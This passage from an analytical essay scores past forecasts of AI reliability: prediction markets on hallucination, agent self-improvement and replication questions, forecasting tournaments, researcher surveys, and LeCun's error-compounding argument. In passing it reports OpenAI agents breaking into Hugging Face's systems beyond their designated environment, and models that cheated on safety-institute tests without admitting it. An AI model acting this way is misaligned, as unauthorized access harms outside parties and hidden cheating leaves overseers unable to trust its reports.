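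*When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), which opened on the same day, had the opposite result. Its 49 forecasters gave a median date of 16 November 2024, but Metaculus resolved it as 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. Metaculus users expected this modest improvement six months too late, so their excessive optimism about a fivefold improvement doesn't by itself show that they overrated progress on hallucination.

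### When is hallucination "fixed"?

Manifold's two main markets on hallucination are based on Emily Bender's remark, quoted from Fortune (2023), that the problem "isn't fixable." Traders bet on whether it will be fixed by the end of 2025 in one market and by the end of 2028 in the other. The 2025 market had 708 traders.

| Date | Fixed by end of 2025 | Fixed by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| An early trade | 33% to 31% | |
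| November 2024 | | 58% |
| April 2025 | | 49% |
| May 2025 | 5% | 50% |
| June 2025 | 5% | |
| November 2025 | 8% | |
| December 2025 | 10% | 45% |
| February 2026 | | 40% |

Traders were much more sceptical about 2025 than Metaculus's forecasters were about a fivefold cut, but the questions differed, since a model can hallucinate five times less than GPT-4 and still hallucinate. The first market on Manifold was due to close in December 2025 and still stood at 10% that month. On the evidence, the answer was No, because OpenAI had written in September that ChatGPT still hallucinated. If it counts as No, even the early price of about a third was a reasonable forecast, with a baseline score of about +42.

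Oddly, the price rose from 5% to 10% as the deadline approached. GPT-5 may have persuaded some traders that a fix was close. Others may have been unsure how the market's creator, a user called SneakySly, would resolve the market. Traders had asked for clearer rules from the beginning, and the rules changed several times as they asked.

At first SneakySly expected the answer to be clear-cut and planned to rely on personal judgement unless someone suggested a better measure. A trader asked how serious the problem was with GPT-4, and SneakySly called it "medium-small". Based on that reply rather than any new information about language models, the trader switched from No to Yes, reasoning that there would be enough progress by 2028 to satisfy this particular judge.

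SneakySly then set a much stricter rule, under which the market would resolve No if anyone had published a prompt that SneakySly could copy and use to make a model hallucinate. Another trader, AdamK, objected that this was closer to a test for jailbreaks, because people would search for prompts that caused failures. AdamK suggested counting a report from OpenAI that a model hallucinated 99% less often than GPT-4. SneakySly agreed, and then proposed accepting a reputable article that reported a reduction of 95% or more.

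| Standard | Reduction required |
|---|---|
| SneakySly's own judgement | Not stated |
| No copied prompt produces a hallucination | Complete |
| OpenAI reports 99% fewer hallucinations | 100-fold |
| A reputable article reports 95% fewer | 20-fold |
| Metaculus's question, for comparison | 5-fold |

These standards are far apart. GPT-5's 4.3-fold reduction is a cut of 77%, while a 95% cut would have required an error rate of about 1% on the same prompts. The 95% rule also didn't specify which model to compare against, and one trader asked about this when SneakySly repeated the rule on *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* Another trader, who saw the rule late, had understood the market differently.

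According to Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*, SneakySly further clarified in May 2025 that the evaluation would cover the whole product, including web search and citations. This makes a Yes resolution easier to reach, because a model that can look things up makes fewer false statements. Yet the price fell from 50% that month to 40% in February 2026. Less time remained for a fix, and traders had perhaps become less hopeful. The price combines their views about the technology with their guesses about how SneakySly will resolve the market, and the two can't be separated from the price alone.

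In a related Manifold market, traders bet on how hallucination might be solved by 2028 for the vast majority of applications. In May 2025, they gave 53% to "It won't be", 15% to access to the internet and scientific databases, and 9% to larger models with more data and reinforcement learning. The 53% is close to the 50% on the yes/no market at the time, although the two questions are worded differently.

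Some of the traders' arguments were better than the questions. On the 2025 market, CollinGray pointed out that a developer can always reduce false answers by making a model hedge more, though this also loses some correct ones. CollinGray asked whether a model would count as fixed if it was right 80% of the time, wrong 0.1% of the time and otherwise admitted ignorance. Google's top model later improved mainly by hedging more. CollinGray described well how the problem would shrink, but thought the market's price was too low and so misjudged when it would be fixed.

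Later markets had more precise rules. Manifold's *Before 2027, will OpenAI release a frontier model …* requires a leading OpenAI model, without internet access, to decline at least five SimpleQA questions for each one it answers falsely. The larger GPT-5 model with reasoning declined one for every eight false answers, while the small gpt-5-thinking-mini already declined two for every false answer. The market price was 63% in March 2026, but only five people had traded, compared with 708 in the vague 2025 market.

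A model could satisfy the precise five-to-one requirement without answering any question correctly, by refusing 95% of them and getting the other 5% wrong. One of Manifold's related questions, by contrast, was too vague. It asked whether made-up facts would fall below 1% "on specific corpora" before 2025, and Manifold showed it at 38%. Like Suleyman's 20% threshold, the 1% figure means little without a named test.

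### Agents that improve, copy themselves or cause harm

Interest in agents rose quickly after Auto-GPT appeared. About five weeks later, in early May 2023, Metaculus opened a question on whether an agent would improve itself before July. It drew 226 forecasters, over three times as many as the fivefold question. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and the question resolved No, according to Metaculus' *Before July 1, 2023, will an agentized-LLM system improve itself?* (2023). The crowd's baseline score of 81.3 corresponds to a typical forecast of about 12% over the question's 58 days.

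Metaculus' *Will an LLM pass an ARA evaluation before 2025?* (2023) concerned *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers, obtain money or computing power and cope with obstacles without human help. The question opened in October 2023, 15 months before its deadline, and resolved No. It had 39 forecasters, and their final forecast was 1%. The score of 71.8 corresponds to a typical forecast of about 18%.

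The crowd was right about both questions. Agents' short time horizons in that period support its scepticism, since an agent would need many steps to copy itself to a new computer and pay for it. But these two questions test the forecasters less than the fivefold question did, because it was fairly easy to doubt that agents would do something so far beyond their abilities at the time.

Metaculus users took a similar view of GPT-5. Another question, from March 2023, was whether the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, would find that GPT-5 could replicate autonomously. In December 2024, eight months before GPT-5 came out, 106 forecasters put the chance at 1.8%, according to Metaculus' *Will ARC find that GPT-5 has autonomous replication capabilities?* (2023).

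Forecasters expected harm sooner. In *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported to have …* (2023), Metaculus asked when someone would first use such an agent to do significant harm in the real world. The median date among the 43 forecasters was 5 May 2024. They gave a 75% chance to a date before 13 January 2025 and a 4.3% chance to one after 30 December 2026. The question was still unresolved in June 2025, and Metaculus had scheduled its resolution for 1 January 2027.

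The crowd's forecast was probably too early, though Metaculus could still choose a past date when it resolves the question. One candidate is July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The question is about people who use an agent to do harm, and nobody had set those agents to attack Hugging Face, so the incident counts only under a lenient reading. That reading would put the event between mid-January 2025 and the end of 2026, a period to which the crowd had given roughly a one-in-five chance.

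The incident fits another Metaculus question much better. In June 2025, the median forecast for when an AI would gain unauthorized access to systems outside its designated environment was 6 June 2029. The break-in at Hugging Face appears to be such a case, and it happened almost three years before that date. This error runs in the opposite direction from that of the 2023 forecasters, who had expected harm too soon.

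Around the beginning of 2024, a Manifold user called ahalekelly opened the market *Will AutoGPT-style AI Agents mostly work before the end of 2024?*. In the description, ahalekelly wrote that Auto-GPT and BabyAGI got stuck in loops and that most people preferred to use a model directly. ahalekelly later suggested summarizing the current state of an industry as an example of a suitable task. The agent would plan its own searches and produce a better result than a single search could. The outcome would depend on ahalekelly's own trials and on how commonly people used agents for work.

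Manifold's traders gave this a 20% chance in September 2024 and 17% near the end of the year. By then ahalekelly was leaning towards resolving the market at 50% or 75%, which Manifold allows as a compromise between Yes and No. The reasoning models o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could reflect on their own work without getting stuck, which ahalekelly saw as the ability the question was about. A trader replied that o1 isn't an agent, because it thinks and then gives one answer, and that it still lost track of its task when placed in a loop. The trader's team had also tried Devin, the AI software engineer, and not found it useful.

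When a market can resolve to a compromise like this, its price is an estimate of the payout rather than of the probability of the event. At 17%, a No share costs Ṁ0.83. It pays Ṁ0.50 if the market resolves at 50%, a loss of 40%, and Ṁ0.25 if it resolves at 75%, a loss of 70%. A trader who bought No at that price, judging correctly that agents didn't yet work, would have lost money in either case.

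The trader's argument was stronger. Reasoning models did become the basis for better agents, but at the end of 2024 they were not yet agents that mostly worked on the tasks ahalekelly had described. Manifold advertised on the same page that its forecasts were on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That may well be true across thousands of markets on elections and sport, but it is little reason to trust a market with 60 traders and an outcome that depends on one person's impression.

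Few questions on either site in 2022 and 2023 were about safeguards or fact-checking. Perhaps there was little reason to bet on jailbreaks because few people doubted that they would continue. The platforms' record therefore covers only two of the four weaknesses.

### Why closing forecasts flatter a crowd

People who look up an old question see the last forecast first. For a question with a deadline, this is usually the least informative forecast, because nearly all the time in which the event could have happened has passed. The table compares each crowd's actual score with the score it would have received for its closing forecast alone.

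| Question | Closing forecast | Score for closing forecast alone | Actual baseline score | Typical forecast over the question's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold cut in hallucination | 10% | +85 | −85.7 | 72% |
| Agent improves itself | 1% | +99 | +81.3 | 12% |
| Model passes a replication test | 1% | +99 | +71.8 | 18% |

The average is +94 for the closing forecasts and +22 for the actual scores. The Brier score shows a similar gap. On the fivefold question, it is 0.01 at the close and about 0.52 for the typical forecast, which is about twice as bad as answering 50%.

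Questions about dates have the same problem. A question on when GPT-5 would be announced opened in March 2023, and about 1,200 people took part. The final median was 14 August 2025, a week after the actual date, but it doesn't show what they expected in 2023.

Metaculus also has a *spot score*, which counts only the forecast at one moment, usually when the site first reveals the Community Prediction. For the fivefold question, that was 14 June 2023, two days after it opened. Forecasts made closer to the deadline can't improve a spot score, but the score depends on the few people who forecast first. A fairer comparison would use forecasts made a fixed time before the deadline, such as one year.

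A closing forecast makes forecasters look better than they were only if the question stays open until the answer is nearly known. The question about harm from agents closed on 10 June 2023, less than four weeks after it opened, so its median forecast of May 2024 did not benefit from late information. That forecast has turned out clearly worse than the others.

### Earlier Metaculus forecasts about AI

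A larger set of questions closed to forecasts well before their answers were known. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with prize money. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) reviewed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered AI benchmark performance, computing power, the number of research papers and economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

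The forecasts were only a little better than chance. They averaged 0.70 on a logarithmic score for numerical questions, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and about 70% of the forecasts did better than that. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than usual, or that forecasters may have worked less carefully on them despite the prizes.

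Taken together, the forecasts leaned towards neither faster nor slower progress, because opposite errors offset each other. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though that could have been chance. Prieto saw a possible pattern in which AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but warned that some of the other measures had little to do with AI. For instance, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers mostly contains machines built for scientific simulations.

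The two hallucination questions of June 2023 loosely fit this pattern. Forecasters were too slow to expect a general gain in factual accuracy, which developers measure with tests, and too optimistic about a fivefold drop in false statements, which is closer to what users notice. Two questions about one company's models are too few to confirm the pattern.

Prieto also found that when progress was slower than the crowd's median forecast, the result was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, a result between the 10th and the 50th would be four times as likely as one below the 10th. So when Metaculus users expected too much of AI, they were often wrong by a wide margin, as in December 2024, when they gave an 80% chance to a fivefold cut with about 200 days left for it to happen.

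How far ahead people were forecasting and how many of them took part did not explain the errors. Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than those less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters did not get better scores. Most of the tournament's questions had about 25 to 100 forecasters (the fivefold question had 65), and Prieto thought that adding people beyond such numbers helps very little.

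## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Anyone can join a Metaculus question and leave after one guess, whereas tournament organisers recruit particular people, keep them working for weeks or months and reward accuracy. In a survey, hundreds or thousands of specialists each spend a few minutes on their answers. Researchers used tournaments and surveys in 2022 and 2023 to collect many figures about AI. Hardly any directly concern the four weaknesses, and most are about what models would be able to do, which bears only indirectly on reliability.

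### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts on one of these subjects, and the rest were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. They discussed the questions in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

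Sources disagree about how many participants were superforecasters. An article by Hadshar and the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the questions on AI risk. The two numbers are probably swapped, since 89 superforecasters and 80 experts would fit both the total and the table. Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI risk questions.

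By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute reviewed those 38 in September 2025, and its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI. The tests are MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level), QuALITY (questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

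| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If the four questions had been yes/no, the average baseline scores would have been about −274 for the superforecasters and −124 for the experts. This conversion is rough because participants forecast a range of possible scores or dates.

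Over all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The experts did better on AI but not overall, partly because they did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

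In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Four questions are too few to show whether the experts did better on AI because they knew the field or because specialists tend to expect their own field to advance quickly.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. Superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. But participants who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly, so the results did not show which forecast to trust.

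### Medians and simple rules

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But taking the median doesn't cancel out an error that nearly everyone shares, so it didn't protect against underestimating AI.

The institute also compared people's forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm, although they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat the trend algorithm.

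This reflects less badly on the forecasters than it seems to, because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" is a very good forecast for both. AI test scores, however, rose quickly in those years. The best result on MATH went from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. Anyone who then predicted no change would have missed every later gain, but a straight line through the two results reaches 100% by about the middle of 2023, when the record was 69.6%.

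The accuracy of the two rules also differed across the four weaknesses. Predicting "no change" gave the right answer on whether models would still hallucinate and whether jailbreaks would still work in 2026. It was very inaccurate for agents, whose time horizons grew from minutes to about a working week, so forecasters needed to extend the trend instead. Forecasters in 2023 had no trend to extend for the rate of hallucination, because nobody had published results for successive models on the same set of questions. That may partly explain why people's guesses about it varied so much.

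### Capability and reliability

None of the four AI tests in the tournament measured reliability. MMLU, for instance, counts correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so a model that doesn't know an answer should always guess. A model can give more correct answers than its predecessor and still make more false statements, as o3 did on PersonQA. An olympiad medal is evidence that a system can solve very hard problems, but it doesn't measure how often the system invents a source when asked for one.

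The results are evidence against any forecast based on the idea that language models had nearly reached their limits in 2022. They also show that skilled and motivated people can be badly wrong about AI in the same direction.

Forecasters have also sometimes expected too much of AI. On the Metaculus question about a fivefold cut in hallucination, the crowd typically gave about a 72% chance to an event that didn't happen. Raising that forecast to correct for forecasters' usual caution about benchmarks would have made it less accurate.

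### Steinhardt's contest

Few forecasting contests covered both capability and robustness. In one that did, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, used the forecasting platform Hypermind in August 2021 to collect predictions of the best published result on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. The first round predates the forecasts of 2022 and 2023, but it allows predictions about capability and robustness to be compared.

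Two of the tests were MATH and MMLU. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a program can recognize what is happening in a video. The fourth, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures robustness as the share of small photographs a program still sorts correctly into ten categories after an attacker has altered them slightly to mislead it.

| Test | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
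|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Progress was therefore much faster than forecast in mathematics and somewhat slower in robustness. Steinhardt found this a little worrying because it suggested that capabilities were advancing quickly while safety was not.

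The evidence that capability progressed faster than forecast is stronger than the evidence that robustness progressed more slowly. The results on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance. If the forecasters had been calibrated and the four tests independent, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two or more such misses. The robustness result was towards the low end of the forecast but inside the range, so it could easily have been due to chance.

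The forecasters' error on MATH was partly due to timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, their forecast would have been slightly too high.

Better pay and better software evidently didn't stop forecasters from underestimating progress. In the Hypermind tournament, the prize money came to about $80 per participant for each test, and the software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, for a forecast of MATH scores in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% by then, and models had reached that level four years early.

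Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the next round in July 2022. A year later, *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results. The MATH record of 69.6% was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU record was at the 66th, both close to the middle. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters gave a median of 72.5% for MMLU and were far off on that test for the second year in a row.

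Steinhardt ranked the persuasion tournament's AI experts next, then its superforecasters, and put Hypermind last. He based the ranking on only two tests and included himself in it. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he judged its forecasts for 2024 against Metaculus's forecasts at the time. But the institute's review two years later also found the experts ahead of the superforecasters on both tests.

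In their first forecasts for the MATH benchmark, around July 2022, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%. They were apparently unaware that Minerva had just reached 50%, and they later raised their forecasts. Some of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about recent results. One participant in both contests withdrew from the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result months before it was public.

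Steinhardt had written down his reasons, so he could check those as well. He had correctly expected larger models and better step-by-step reasoning to help with mathematics. But he forgot that developers also train larger models on more data, and he hadn't considered that the next record might come from a model with less specialised mathematical training than Minerva. He called his reasoning "good but not great". Hardly any of the executives who predicted an end to hallucination gave enough detail for their reasoning to be checked this way.

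The 2023 review covers only MATH and MMLU, so the contrast between capability and robustness is based on one year and one image test, CIFAR-10. Applying it to language models is a large extrapolation. CIFAR-10 attackers can make only small changes to a picture, and there are ten possible answers, whereas someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can write anything, and "forbidden" has no exact boundary. Chatbot developers can also monitor conversations and fix a weakness after an attack, which the image test doesn't allow for.

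Like attacks on image classifiers, Kolter's automatic jailbreaks relied on small additions that mislead a model. But the UK AI Security Institute found that more capable language models were hardly more robust, which is better evidence than the image test for forecasting robustness separately from capability. Slow progress on CIFAR-10 would also have been a poor guide to the robustness of the best-defended chatbots.

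### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2022 Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have forecast even worse than Hypermind's participants. A year later, after seeing the tournament, he was more impressed by experts. He thought experts might put more effort into a tournament than into the hallway conversations on which he had based his earlier view. A survey takes more effort than a hallway conversation but less than a tournament.

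AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran two large expert surveys. For the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied between June and August 2022, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 it contacted researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that respondents took a median of about 16 minutes and received $50 or an equivalent reward; the reward did not depend on the accuracy of their forecasts.

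Researchers in industry were the people most likely to have seen unreleased models, but they were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted.

The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks. About 250 people estimated when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Several were tasks for an AI agent, and by late 2026 some of the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

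| Task, without further human help | Even chance expected by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a specification | 2028 | Probably feasible already |
| Download a language model and train it to do better on a chosen test | 2028 | Probably feasible already |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper fit for a leading conference | About 2042 | Forecast looks much too late |
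| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | About 2045 | Forecast was much too late |

The verdicts on the website and the language model are inferences from time horizons. The survey set no success rate, and an agent that completes week-long software tasks half the time can probably do both at least sometimes. Building a website that handles payments securely every time would be harder. Even so, the researchers' forecast was far better than Palihapitiya's.

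METR's staff already rated recent models borderline above the bar at designing new tests of AI. In mathematics, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* describes AI proving dozens of obscure theorems. Its author had predicted in January that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top journal that year. She first judged that the prediction had failed, then found the case more ambiguous than she had thought. Whether or not her prediction failed, the 2045 forecast for the research paper was much too late.

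Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* applies the Brier score to an earlier edition of the same survey. The experts had expected nine milestones by the time of the review, and by its count ten had been reached. Their score was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 they would have got by giving every milestone a 50% chance. It would have been worse if they had expected each development 1.5 times sooner or 1.5 times later. So AI researchers had no consistent tendency towards caution that a reader in 2022 could have corrected for.

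### Items on truth, explanation and jailbreaks

Two of the 39 tasks come close to factual reliability. In one, AI answers easily googled factual questions better than an expert with internet access. In the other, it does the same for open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when the microwave goes on. Neither is among the tasks that Grace and colleagues list as expected to take more than ten years, so respondents gave both at least an even chance of being achieved by 2033. In one version of the survey question, the expected date for the open-ended task moved about two years closer between the two surveys.

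These forecasts are hard to score because OpenAI published error rates for its models on everyday prompts, but not for human experts answering the same prompts. The survey's wording also allows for a system that beats the expert on average but occasionally makes something up, which an expert might never do.

In a more direct item, the researchers asked whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. A true reason had to describe the system's actual decision process correctly and in a form people could understand, whether or not the decision was right. Of 912 respondents, only 20% gave users better than even odds of knowing these reasons, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning 10% to 40%.

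The deadline is still two years away, but some evidence supports the pessimists. Most of the models that cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's tests didn't admit it, and a model that misreports what it did is unlikely to explain reliably why it did it. Researchers might still find the reasons by examining a model's internal workings, and the wording seems to allow this method if users can see the results.

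The survey also covered eleven traits that at least some leading systems might have in 2043, including susceptibility to jailbreaks. The median answer was "even chance" or higher for every trait except power-seeking. The forecast about jailbreaks could hardly prove wrong, because one vulnerable system near the frontier would be enough to fulfill it.

Eighty-six percent of respondents also thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but this isn't a forecast. Someone may be concerned about an outcome because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the answers.

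### Language specialists before ChatGPT

Researchers in natural language processing, the field that builds language models, might have known most about the models' weaknesses. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them in May and June 2022. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports results for 327 researchers, about 5% of the 6,323 who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, and Americans were heavily overrepresented.

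Respondents to the survey marked how far they agreed with general statements and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree. No item covered truthfulness, jailbreaks or agents. The survey took place half a year before ChatGPT, and the organisers evidently didn't consider hallucination one of the controversies most worth asking about.

Only 17% of respondents agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field this century. About half thought that some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, or strong assumptions built in by experts.

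None of these views had been clearly disproved by 2026. Models have improved enormously without built-in grammar, which counts against the second group, but their claim would still be true if even one important problem needed it. Those who doubted scaling can reply, as Marcus could about his seventh prediction, that developers have done more than enlarge their models. Thirty percent agreed that funding and jobs in the field would fall by at least half within ten years, and that prediction can at least be settled in 2032.

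Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views are easier to score. They expected 47% to agree with the statement about scaling, nearly three times the true figure. Those who said they were completely confident made larger errors than those who said they were slightly confident. These errors are a good reason to distrust claims about what "most experts" expected of language models in 2022, including Steinhardt's guess about the typical researcher.

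### Why the wording matters

Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change forecasts about AI. In the AI Impacts surveys, half the respondents received a probability and named the year when it would apply, while the other half received a number of years and gave a probability. In 2023, AI Impacts asked both groups when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group naming years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the group giving probabilities put it 34 years away.

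People given the first version forecast a date of 2040 and people given the second forecast 2057, although the two groups came from the same population and answered on the same days. Grace and colleagues give the versions equal weight, which is reasonable because nobody knows which is more accurate, but this means the combined date of 2047 depends partly on the survey's design.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a larger effect. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do all occupations by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are about 70 years apart.

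Some answers are logically inconsistent. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents were asked only about cases where this happened because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts suggested that the difference might be due to chance, because only about 150 people answered each version. The following year 1,321 people answered the broad question and 661 the narrow one, and the medians were again 5% and 10%.

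Readers can also later disagree about what a question meant. One milestone was for AI to transcribe speech with background noise and various accents as well as a typical human. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, one person planned to mark it as not yet achieved because they thought the standard was the best human transcribers. Another pointed out that the wording was "typical".

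The forecasts for 2028, the earliest that can be checked, have a further weakness because half the respondents were not asked about that year. They gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers to estimate the probabilities for earlier years. Someone who thought a task 80% likely by 2033 never said how likely it was by 2028.

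## Predictions derived from theory

Forecasters in tournaments and surveys estimated how fast AI would improve. Other researchers in 2023 tried to derive limits from the way language models work. Three of their arguments implied that models would remain unreliable. The first was that errors build up as a model writes, the second that training itself produces false statements, and the third that safeguards weaken bad behaviour but leave it in place.

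### Errors that compound

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one on the basis of those before it. Models of this kind are called *autoregressive*. LeCun's argument starts from the chance, e, that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If that chance is the same at every step, the steps are independent and the model can never find its way back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

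(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per token, e, is 0.01, an answer has about a 37% chance of being correct at 100 tokens and about a 0.004% chance at 1,000. Halving e only doubles the length at which an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, from 69 tokens to 138. To get 90% of its 1,000-token answers right, a model could make only one error in about 9,500 tokens.

On a slide from July 2023, LeCun (2023) concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" and "cannot be made factual", and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He showed the same slide at Harvard in March 2024, in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), and was still calling the models doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In a May 2023 talk at Northeastern University, he had predicted that in five years "no one in their right mind" would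 use such models, according to a listener's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023).

The formula implies that a longer output is less likely to be right, but reasoning models write many more tokens and make fewer errors. GPT-5 made less than half as many major errors on everyday prompts when it reasoned first. In a small 2025 example from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out letter by letter and found one.

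In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its premises that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent and permanent. Independence fails if errors cluster in hard questions. Suppose a model never errs on half the questions and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average is still 1% per step, but it gets about 57% of 100-step answers and 50% of 1,000-step answers right, because it gets the easy half right at any length. Real agents show some of this clustering, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on most of METR's tasks near its time horizon.

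The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps but then has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and repairing the mistake. On a long task, the probability that it is on track at any given moment is 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. The repair rate is invented, but models did get better at repair. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) examined a sample of failed runs, 31 of them by GPT-4, and found that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

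On 27 March 2023, Gwern (2023), a pseudonymous writer on AI, had already objected on Twitter that errors need not get steadily worse, and gave as an example "inner-monologue", in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. In a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" but stood by his conclusion.

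In the same interview, LeCun also argued that a model can't think harder about a harder question, because it uses a fixed amount of computation on each token. This conflicts with his first argument, because a model can think harder by writing more tokens, and according to the compounding formula that should make it worse. He also expected that systems would soon plan their answers before giving them, and that their design would be very different from an autoregressive model's. Reasoning models, which became public six months after the interview, do plan first, but they write the plan one token at a time.

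Whether the slide was wrong therefore depends on what counts as a "major redesign". According to bitdribble's notes, LeCun allowed in 2023 that adding a planner or a *chain of thought* (the written-out reasoning) to a language model could solve the problem. He later described chain of thought to Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, as "a very, very inefficient way of coercing autoregressive prediction systems" to approach reasoning. It may be inefficient, but it still helps, and it left the basic design unchanged. The claim about long answers looks wrong, since models of the kind he called doomed now complete long tasks that were far beyond GPT-4. His five-year forecast runs until May 2028, though the leading models of late 2026 were still autoregressive.

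### A half-life for agents

The formula has been more useful for agents, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need for the task. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon, h. Its chance of completing a task of length t is

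(½)^(t ÷ h)

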